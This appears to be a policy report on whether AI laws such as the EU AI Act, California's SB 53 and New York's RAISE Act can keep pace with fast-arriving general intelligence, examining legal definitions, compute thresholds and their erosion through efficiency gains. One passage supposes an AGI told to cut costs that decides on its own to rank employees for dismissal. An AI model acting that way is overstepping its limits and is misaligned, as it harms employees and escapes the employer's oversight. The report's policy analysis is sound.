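# Whether general-purpose AI regulation can adapt if general intelligence arrives quickly

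## What general-purpose AI laws are and what it means for them to adapt

General-purpose AI laws place duties on companies that develop AI models able to do many kinds of work, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024, the European Union, South Korea and three US states have passed laws that cover such models. The technology was changing quickly while these laws were being drafted, and it has kept changing since. The question is whether the laws can keep up if AI that matches people across most cognitive work arrives by 2036.

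Political leaders have begun to treat that prospect as near. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said in a 2025 speech that the EU had negotiated its current budget expecting AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that the expected date had since moved to 2026. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) opens its case for a European preparedness plan with her remark. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI development might soon involve little or no human work, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He has also acknowledged that the existing approach may not always be enough as capabilities grow, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Neither politician gave a method for estimating the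 timing. Negele and colleagues examined trends and expert opinion, and they call the arrival of AGI between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, plausible but very uncertain.

The laws are also new. The Commission has been able to fine model developers under the EU's AI Act only since August 2026, and New York's statute takes effect in January 2027. Their first decade therefore covers most of the years in question.

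### General-purpose models and general intelligence

"General-purpose AI model" is a legal category that includes models already on sale. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the AI Act's definitions, defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Act also distinguishes a model from a system, which is the product that someone builds on the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model.

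The Act places its strictest duties on an upper tier of these models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. None of the laws discussed here appears to use AGI as a legal category. The AI Act requires a general-purpose model to be competent across a wide range of tasks but doesn't compare it with people, so a model can qualify even if it does most of its tasks worse than a trained person.

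Other authors define AGI differently. Negele and colleagues limit their own working definition to "economically useful" cognitive work, and they note that writers use different milestones and that some reject the concept outright. Writers disagree partly over which tasks count and partly over whether the standard is an ordinary person or a specialist. Reliability matters too, since AI systems are uneven. When Negele and colleagues wrote, in 2025, the best systems were winning gold medals at international mathematics olympiads but still sometimes failing at simple visual reasoning. Looking at the same systems, someone who counts peak performances will date AGI earlier, perhaps by years, than someone who wants dependable work across a whole occupation. The word "most" in the working definition allows for some weak spots. "Cognitive" excludes physical work such as folding laundry, which the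 systems of 2025 also could not do reliably.

### Why law tends to trail technology

Two ideas from the study of technology policy explain why adaptation is difficult. The first is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can steer it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, firms and public services rely on the technology, and steering it has become slow and expensive.

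The EU's AI Act was first drafted before general-purpose AI became widely popular. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts that the popularity of such systems took EU legislators by surprise. It also explains that the draft was poorly suited to them because a system with no single purpose is hard to place in a risk category that depends on purpose. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models before the Act became law.

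In July 2026, after "nudification" apps had already spread, the EU banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says providers should correct misuse after release, but only as far as is reasonable given how they distributed the system, for example as open source. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can quickly block abusive requests, but one that has published the model for anyone to download can do much less, however much the regulator has learned about the harm.

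The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology. Negele and colleagues estimate that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have grown roughly a thousandfold between the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and August 2025, when the rules on general-purpose models began to apply. This figure describes the pace of investment in training, but it is little direct evidence about risk because ability does not rise in proportion to compute.

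A parliament may not know what to put in a law and may need four years to pass it, and solving one of these problems would not solve the other. Drafters usually respond by using broad terms that describe what a technology does rather than how it works, and by letting a regulator fill in the detail later. Broad terms last longer but leave companies less sure of what the law requires. Leaving detail to regulators and standards bodies moves decisions away from elected legislators. Gstrein and colleagues see the AI Act as a turn from reactive to proactive regulation, but they list its enforceability, democratic legitimacy and durability as open questions.

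### The laws examined

**The EU AI Act.** The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it deals with uses of AI. It prohibits nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, and regulates others based on their risk. Chapter V covers general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them, and developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines, which took effect a year later, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the developers. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Omnibus, is the Act's first substantive amendment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital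 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not change the definition of a general-purpose model.

**California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which US state laws define mainly by training compute. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

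**New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act** places similar duties on large frontier developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, published by the legal news service Mondaq in April 2026.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a frontier model safety bill, in 2026. Under the state's default rule, a bill passed before June takes effect on the following 1 January unless it specifies another date.

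South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it has applied since 22 January 2026. The law supports the AI industry and requires developers and operators, among other things, to label the output of generative AI and manage the risks of systems that it classes as high-impact. It also sets safety duties for systems trained with more than a set amount of compute.

The United States has no comparable federal statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act of 2026, which would create federal requirements for frontier AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. There is agreement on the general aims, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes states and countries as still divided over key definitions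 and scope. It warns that such details have often held up legislation.

The United Kingdom had no frontier AI statute at the start of December 2026. In its account of Burnham's committee appearance, 10 Downing Street named only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On frontier models, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them evaluations by the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body.

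This could change. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to the same announcement, ministers would explore using the cyber bill and the wider regime against loss of control, which is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government is still struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

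### Statutes and the rules made under them

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. The AI Act is one, although its formal title includes the word "regulation", which in the EU means a law that binds directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on any change to it.

Many statutes also authorise a government or an agency to make further rules, often called secondary rules. South Korea's Act, for example, leaves the compute threshold for its safety duties to a presidential decree, which the government can revise without going back to the National Assembly. In the EU the main instrument is the delegated act, a binding rule that the Commission can use to change or supplement non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. The recent Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August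 2027 that identify where existing product safety law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice.

The Commission can also adopt implementing acts, which set common rules for carrying out a law. It may do so under the Omnibus for labelling AI-generated content if it finds the industry's code of practice inadequate.

Non-binding texts supplement the binding rules. Standards bodies write technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance, and the Commission publishes guidelines on how it interprets the law. The most important of these texts for general-purpose models is the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Those duties still apply to companies that don't sign the Code.

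How quickly and how far a rule can change depends on its level. The Commission can revise guidelines on its own authority, but it cannot use a delegated act to rewrite the essential parts of the AI Act, even in an urgent case.

### Reach, fit and speed

"Adapt" can mean several things, and a law may manage one of them without the others. Three tests keep them separate.

**Reach** is whether a law still covers the systems that matter. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model applies however a developer puts the model on the market, so a company cannot escape its duties by switching from a chatbot to a downloadable file. But the definition excludes models used only for research before release, however capable they are, which leaves a gap in the Act's reach.

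**Fit** is whether the duties suit the risks. The new ban on non-consensual sexual images fits reasonably well. It prohibits selling any system built to produce such images, but prohibits selling other systems only if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack adequate safeguards. Developers of ordinary image generators can therefore keep selling them if they install safeguards. The Act's original rule on AI literacy fit less well. It required every company that provided or used AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology. By 2026 legislators had concluded that this duty was too strict for some companies, especially small ones, and the Omnibus replaced it with a duty to take measures that support AI literacy.

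**Speed** is whether a law, or the rules under it, can change in time to matter. The technical standards for high-risk AI systems were too slow. They were running late as the compliance date approached, so companies faced duties without the technical solutions meant to help them comply. Legislators responded by postponing the duties, just in time. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties would have begun to apply.

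## Whether the legal definition of a general-purpose model covers general intelligence

An AGI that a company sold in Europe would almost certainly be a general-purpose AI model under Article 3(63) of the AI Act. The definition sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum, so a model cannot be too capable to qualify. It is less clear whether the definition covers models that are powerful in only one field, or systems whose general ability comes from several models and the software around them. The Act's rules for high-risk uses raise a separate problem, because they depend on what a system is for.

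### The definition, element by element

Article 3(63) refers to "an AI model" and uses the word "including" to introduce self-supervision, the training method behind today's language models, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data. Self-supervision is therefore an example rather than a requirement, so a developer that reached AGI by another training method would not be exempt on that ground.

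The Act does not define "significant generality." The closest it comes is Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Under that recital, a model is significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision. An AGI by definition matches people across most cognitive tasks, so it is hard to read "generality" in a way that excludes it.

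The model must also be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023), written while the Act was still a draft, compares four ways of judging this. A regulator could count the tasks, measure how well the system does them, test how easily it adapts to new ones, or look for emergence (abilities that appear only as a model grows). Counting requires an agreed list of tasks. O*NET, a database of American occupations, has 19,500 task statements, but it lists recommending economic policies and advising on them as two tasks. Counting alone also overrates weak systems, since a crude autocomplete program could in principle write a complex report, but badly.

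The word "competently" in the final text makes performance a criterion alongside the number of tasks, although the Act sets no threshold for either. This vagueness matters for small or specialised models, but an AGI would meet both criteria by definition, and very probably the adaptability criterion too. Emergence is the least useful of the four criteria because nobody can reliably identify it in advance, and Uuk and colleagues would not exclude a system merely for lacking it.

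The last positive element is that others can integrate the model into "a variety of downstream systems". The test is whether integration is possible, so a company that refused to license its AGI and offered only its own assistant would still meet it. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market but another company builds the model into a product that it sells there, the Commission regards that second company as the model's provider. The law would still cover the AGI, but the duties would fall on a company that might know little about how the developer trained it.

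The exclusion for models still in development is the one element that might leave an AGI outside.

### The Commission's narrower test

A company can't easily check whether its model has "significant generality". In July 2025 the European Commission offered a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. As a first indication, a model counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

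The compute figure is roughly what developers typically use to train the kind of model recital 98 describes, one with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of generality and may in future use benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability.

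A model that passes the test is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include a model that only transcribes speech, even if trained with 10^24 FLOP, and one that generates songs with lyrics. In exceptional cases, a model that fails the test is still general-purpose if it has significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

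The guidelines can narrow the law in practice, even though they cannot amend the broad wording of Article 3(63). Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission alone enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on these guidelines. A company whose model falls outside them therefore has little reason to expect an investigation, and without a case the Court may never rule on the definition.

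Little of this narrowing would affect an AGI, because a system that did most cognitive work would have to read and write. Even if its developer somehow trained it with less than 10^23 FLOP, the exception for unusually general models would keep it within the definition. The narrowing might instead exclude powerful specialist models.

### A protein model outside the test

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies some information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function, and the model fills in the rest. The models have 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Researchers can download the smallest for free, while the developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the other two only through its own service, with safety filters.

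In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU does not currently regulate models like ESM3 for their possible use in biological weapons, but should. They divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make it easier to design, build and weaponise the agent and to learn from tests, which are four of the seven. These ratings are subjective and not based on experiments, and other researchers they cite think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

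Their legal argument does not depend on the size of that risk. They find the statute ambiguous because it does not specify whether generality within one field is enough. ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, and other software can use its output to screen or rank proteins. It also performs several different tasks, such as predicting structures and generating new sequences, but all of them are within protein science. The Commission's guidelines make the case against inclusion the stronger one, since ESM3 produces proteins and not human language.

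Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can be a model with systemic risk. This fits awkwardly with Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating such models and gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input and output. Legislators evidently had biology in mind, but the annex applies to a biological model only if the model already qualifies as general-purpose.

Two points weaken the case. Qureshi and colleagues do not discuss the guidelines' exception for models that fail the test but are general anyway, which would let the Commission include ESM3 without amending the guidelines. Their compute figure for the smallest model, the version that anyone can copy, also looks wrong. They report 1.07×10^24 FLOP, well above the Commission's threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens,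 the small units of data that a model reads. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that they give, that is about 6.5×10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold, so this version may fail the test on compute as well as on language. Reaching the reported figure would have taken about 165 passes through the data. The same calculation for the 98-billion-parameter version gives about 4.5×10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

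Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read Article 3(63) broadly and designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, which they consider the easiest short-term step. It could revise the guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by adding a test for generality within a specialised field. Legislators could amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model even if it was not general-purpose, though this would take much longer. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. They prefer combining the first two remedies.

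Because the law is built around generality, its model chapter would cover an AGI that designed proteins as one skill among thousands, but might not cover a specialist model that designed them better.

### Tools, teams of agents and continued learning

The definition covers models, but much of what AI products can do comes from the systems that companies build around them. Article 2 lists providers of AI systems alongside providers of general-purpose models, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it is often unclear where a model ends and a system begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found about twice as many definitions of a system as of a model. They propose defining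 a model as its trained parameters and its architecture, the design that connects them, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

A Chinese case shows why the line between a model and a system built on it matters. A court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the obscene output.

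A system's abilities may come largely from tools and memory outside the model, as when a company gives an existing model long-term memory, a web browser and the ability to run code. The model has not changed under the definitions that Sun and colleagues propose. The company would probably not become a model provider under the European Commission's guidelines either. The Commission regards someone who modifies another developer's model as its new provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and adding tools uses no training compute.

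The law takes some account of tools. Recital 110 lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk, and the Commission advises developers who contest their classification to describe expected tool use. So the original developer of an upper-tier model has to consider what people might attach to it. That works as long as the developer can foresee the additions. If a later company found a combination that turned a middling model into something close to AGI, that company would have no duties under the model chapter, even though it would know the most about the result.

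Teams of cooperating agents, which are programs that pursue goals over many steps, are even harder to classify. If a company built a team from several general-purpose models, each model's provider would have duties for its own model, but the chapter has no separate category for the team. A team of specialist models would fit the chapter less well, because each model might fail the test of generality, and although the whole team might pass it, the team would be a system and not a model. A lawyer could argue that the team is one large model. That argument would be fairly good if the developer had trained the parts together as a single network, but weak if they were separate models that exchange messages. Teams of general-purpose models are more likely for now, since developers generally build agents on large language models that are already general-purpose.

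If a model kept learning and gained new abilities a year after release, the developer's existing duties would cover them. The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, and treats everything the developer does to the model afterwards as part of the same lifecycle. The developer must keep the documentation up to date throughout and, if the model is in the upper tier, must also continuously assess and reduce its risks.

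Copies of the model might learn separately on customers' own computers, which would make it less clear who was modifying what. The Commission suggests that control over the model's weights, its trained parameters, may be an important factor in deciding this. If an AGI designed and trained a successor from scratch, the new pre-training run would start a new lifecycle, with new documentation and its own classification.

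### The argument from intended purpose

The philosopher Federico Faroldi argues that the AI Act is largely inapplicable to AGI because AGI has no intended purpose. He is right only if the Act's duties depend on an intended purpose and an AGI lacks one.

The first claim is true of the rules on high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as recruitment and medical software. *Is the EU AI Act future proof?* (Defossez and Napier, 2026) explains that the Act classifies such a system by the purpose for which someone places it on the market or puts it into service. The second claim is plausible, because a developer could market an AGI as an assistant for any kind of work and name no particular use.

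But the first claim is false of the chapter on general-purpose models, because Article 3(63) defines a model by what it can do, not by its intended purpose. A model qualifies because it has no single use. The objection would have been stronger against an earlier draft. In 2022, according to Uuk and colleagues, the Council defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider intended to perform generally applicable functions, such as translation and speech recognition. Under the final definition, an AGI on the market would have to meet the duties in the model chapter even if its developer declined to say what it was for, so it is too strong to call the whole Act "largely inapplicable".

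A serious objection remains to the high-risk rules, most of which the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Suppose a company tells an AGI to cut costs, and the AGI decides by itself to rank employees for dismissal. A tool sold for that job would be an obvious candidate for the high-risk category. But here the developer sold a general assistant and the employer asked for savings, so neither clearly gave the system the purpose on which its classification depends.

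In the more ordinary case, a company deliberately puts a general system to a high-risk use, and Article 25 of the Act makes that company the provider, with the provider's duties. The European Union strengthened this article in the Omnibus by requiring the original provider to share documentation and known limitations and to give access for testing. However, the original provider is exempt from this requirement if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. An AGI developer could put this prohibition in its terms of use, and a hospital or employer that ignored it would then have to prove the safety of a system it did not build and could not fully inspect.

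Defossez and Napier raise a related problem with systems that change by themselves. They imagine a customer service chatbot that keeps learning after release and, six months later, flags "problematic" customers, decides whom to serve first and has access to sensitive data. They conclude that it has almost certainly become high-risk and that nothing in the Act reclassifies it automatically. "Almost certainly" may be too strong, since the high-risk list covers specific areas and ranking a shop's customers is not obviously one of them. But they are right that a classification based on purpose depends on someone noticing that the purpose has changed. The Commission's lifecycle approach to models does not have this weakness.

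Legislators can write rules that apply regardless of a system's intended purpose, and the Omnibus contains two. The ban on non-consensual sexual images depends partly on what a system can foreseeably produce, whatever its provider intended. The new definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk, covers any component whose failure would endanger health or safety. A component can also meet the definition through its intended purpose, but either test is enough.

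Rewriting the whole high-risk list to cover foreseeable uses would be difficult. People can foreseeably use almost any good chatbot to screen job applications, so nearly every general assistant would become high-risk. Defining the category by intended purpose keeps it small, but an AGI would force legislators to choose between a category that is far too large and one that misses uses nobody declared.

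### Technology neutrality and the case against broad definitions

The model chapter applies to AGI partly because legislators departed from technology neutrality, the principle that laws should regulate what technologies do without singling out particular technologies. The EU has relied on this principle since the late 1990s, notably for telecommunications. During the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy invoked it against a two-tier regime for general-purpose models, arguing that the Act was meant to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself.

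A 2025 study of technology neutrality in the AI Act reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It examines nine policy documents that refer to neutrality or future-proofing, including the final Act, and judges the law on three factors: how open its scope is to new technology, how well it anticipates risks, and whether it has lasting arrangements for enforcement. It finds that neutral drafting helped with the first, because the broad definition of an AI system leaves room for new techniques. But the rules for general-purpose models, which single out one kind of AI, made the Act more future-proof still. Without them, the Act would have regulated mainly by use, and much of it would not have applied to models with no fixed use.

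This analysis interprets texts and does not test how the law performs, but it is persuasive on scope. Article 3(63) of the statute is fairly neutral, since it names no architecture and requires no particular training method. The more specific criteria, the 10^23 FLOP threshold and the ability to generate language, are in guidelines that the Commission can revise without Parliament. Leaving these details to guidelines seems right, even though ESM3 shows that specific guidance can be too narrow after a year.

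Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects to the definition itself, arguing that "general-purpose AI" was hardly used in research before EU legislators adopted it and that the label gives a false sense that regulators can sort and understand a technology that is still changing. In a talk at Cambridge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the same term for a model that does not yet exist and that could quickly learn to behave well in any task environment. Khutsishvili notes that this is closer to AGI than to today's models. She would prefer provisional categories that regulators revise as research advances.

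The confusion over words does not leave AGI outside the definition, because a model of the kind that Russell described would satisfy every positive element of Article 3(63). The definition's breadth is more troubling, since it also covers a modest text generator with a billion parameters. Developers of models outside the systemic-risk tier need only provide documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Those who release such a model under a free and open-source licence can avoid most of the documentation. An AGI could therefore meet the definition and still face only light obligations, unless it also met the separate test for systemic risk.

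A broad definition also creates problems for ordinary companies. Uuk and colleagues cite a survey on the draft definition in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose and another 13% were unsure. The Commission's numerical test is a response to that kind of uncertainty.

Defossez and Napier count the Act's broad, technology-neutral definitions among its strengths, but they doubt that this breadth will work as intended. They think vague wording leads to litigation and leaves companies waiting for the Court of Justice to rule while the technology moves on. They want regulators to look more closely at how developers build AI, including its code and trained weights. This is hard to reconcile with their complaint that compute thresholds lag behind new designs, because a definition written around particular code or weights would probably go out of date faster than the one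 they criticise.

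## Compute thresholds and other triggers for the strictest duties

In practice, the test for systemic risk depends mainly on whether a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. The first AGI would very probably exceed this threshold, since Meta had already trained a model with nearly four times that amount by 2024. Later models might fall below it, because other developers may be able to match the first AGI with far less compute.

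### How a model enters the upper tier

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the text in force since the Omnibus, places a model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of experts.

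The first route requires no benchmark, because the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. It can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, it rejects the arguments and the model stays in the upper tier, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The developer therefore has to show why a model above the threshold should be exempt from the upper tier, while the Commission has to justify including one below it.

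For a model below the threshold, the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which the European Commission's *Recital 111* summarises. They include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access. The Commission must weigh them together. Under one criterion, it must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

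Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that wide use creates risks even if a model is far from the frontier. A slight political bias in a chatbot, for example, matters much more when millions of people consult it. They propose that developers above a certain size report monthly user numbers to the regulator. However, they don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. If an AGI stayed under the compute threshold, this criterion would apply only after the model had spread.

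The capability standard and the compute threshold in the first route can also diverge. Article 3(64), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". That standard rises whenever a developer releases a better model, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model that was among the best in 2024 is still above the threshold today, but its developer could argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models.

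If progress were fast, a relative standard could miss models with the same dangerous capabilities as models it once covered. Suppose a company released an AGI in 2031 and the best models were far ahead of it by 2033. If another company then released a model as capable as the 2031 AGI, it would not match the most advanced models, even though it could do everything that had made the 2031 AGI dangerous. Designation might not help, because it requires capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the first route. The Commission could still rely on the model's impact, but it would have to argue that the impact was equivalent.

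There is a case for removing older capabilities from the triggers for the strictest duties. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), points out that a once risky model may become less so as society adapts or as other AI models help defend against it. But two years may be too short for that, since a hospital, for example, can't replace its computer systems as quickly as a developer can train a model.

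### Higher thresholds in the United States and South Korea

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same 10^26 threshold, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

California adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. A developer counts as a large frontier developer, and must publish a risk framework, only if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

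The revenue test spares small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory could spend years on research without selling anything and then build an AGI. It would be a frontier developer but would not count as a large one until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. If AGI arrived quickly, the laboratory could be exempt from the strictest duties when they mattered most.

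South Korea's government also set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, by decree. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, is in the EU's upper tier but well below the American and Korean thresholds.

### Estimating a model's training compute

During training, a language model predicts the next token, and the developer's software then adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. For each token, the prediction takes about two operations per parameter and the adjustment about four. Adding these gives the rule of thumb applied earlier to ESM3, that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The Commission likewise treats compute in its guidelines as a combined measure of model and training dataset size, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

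Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues compare this estimate with a more detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of only about 6%. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those parameters.

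A regulator can check the result against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed the developer achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. Developers typically achieve 20% to 60% of peak. At 40%, Meta would have needed about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is plausible because large training runs usually last two to four months. It would have crossed the EU's threshold on the eighteenth day.

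The two methods' estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. The difference hardly matters for Llama, but a developer near the threshold could honestly arrive at 7 × 10^24 FLOP with one method and 1.4 × 10^25 with the other. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates to make large discrepancies visible, but concede that this would not expose a developer that falsified the underlying information. To detect falsification, the regulator would need access to the hardware, or records from the cloud companies that rent it out, and its legal power to demand such records is unclear.

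### How efficiency erodes a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, such as better data or a more efficient architecture. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^25 ÷ *r*^*t* FLOP after *t* years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
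|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At the threefold rate, a developer could reach today's threshold-level capability in three years with one twenty-seventh of the compute. At the sixfold rate, it would need only 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the figure the Commission uses as a first sign that a model is general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one of the Commission's examples, a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which took more compute than that, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

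In three years, at the threefold rate, a developer could use just under 10^25 FLOP to train an unregistered model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP today. At the sixfold rate, the model could match one that takes about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP today.

These rates are very uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so threefold is close to their central estimate and sixfold is slightly faster than their upper bound. They measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what the models can do. Erben and colleagues add that experiments at the frontier are prohibitively expensive and that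 breakthroughs tend to be sudden, so real progress may look nothing like the smooth decline in the table.

The leading models stay in the upper tier even as efficiency improves, because developers have generally used the gains to build more capable models rather than to save money. As training compute keeps growing, the leading models move further above the threshold, while cheaper models that match the capabilities of earlier leading models fall below it.

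Growth in compute also brings many unremarkable models into the tier. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models. Such a wide range makes it hard for a regulator to plan its staffing.

A regulator that wants the compute threshold to follow a fixed level of capability has to lower it as efficiency improves, while one that wants it to follow the frontier has to raise it as developers spend more. Erben and colleagues prefer to follow the frontier and recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so that the regulator can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A lower threshold would cover many old models that used a lot of compute inefficiently, unless the rule also excluded models developed before a certain date.

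A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fit Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act, which also tracks the most advanced models, but later models that match today's capabilities with less compute would fall below it sooner. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today would reach the 10^26 threshold after one year and the present threshold of 10^25 after a little over three.

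Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that adjusts itself, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. The regulator would not have to keep revising the figure. But developers could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose, and a company planning next year's model would not know whether that model would exceed it.

### The unfinished review of the EU threshold

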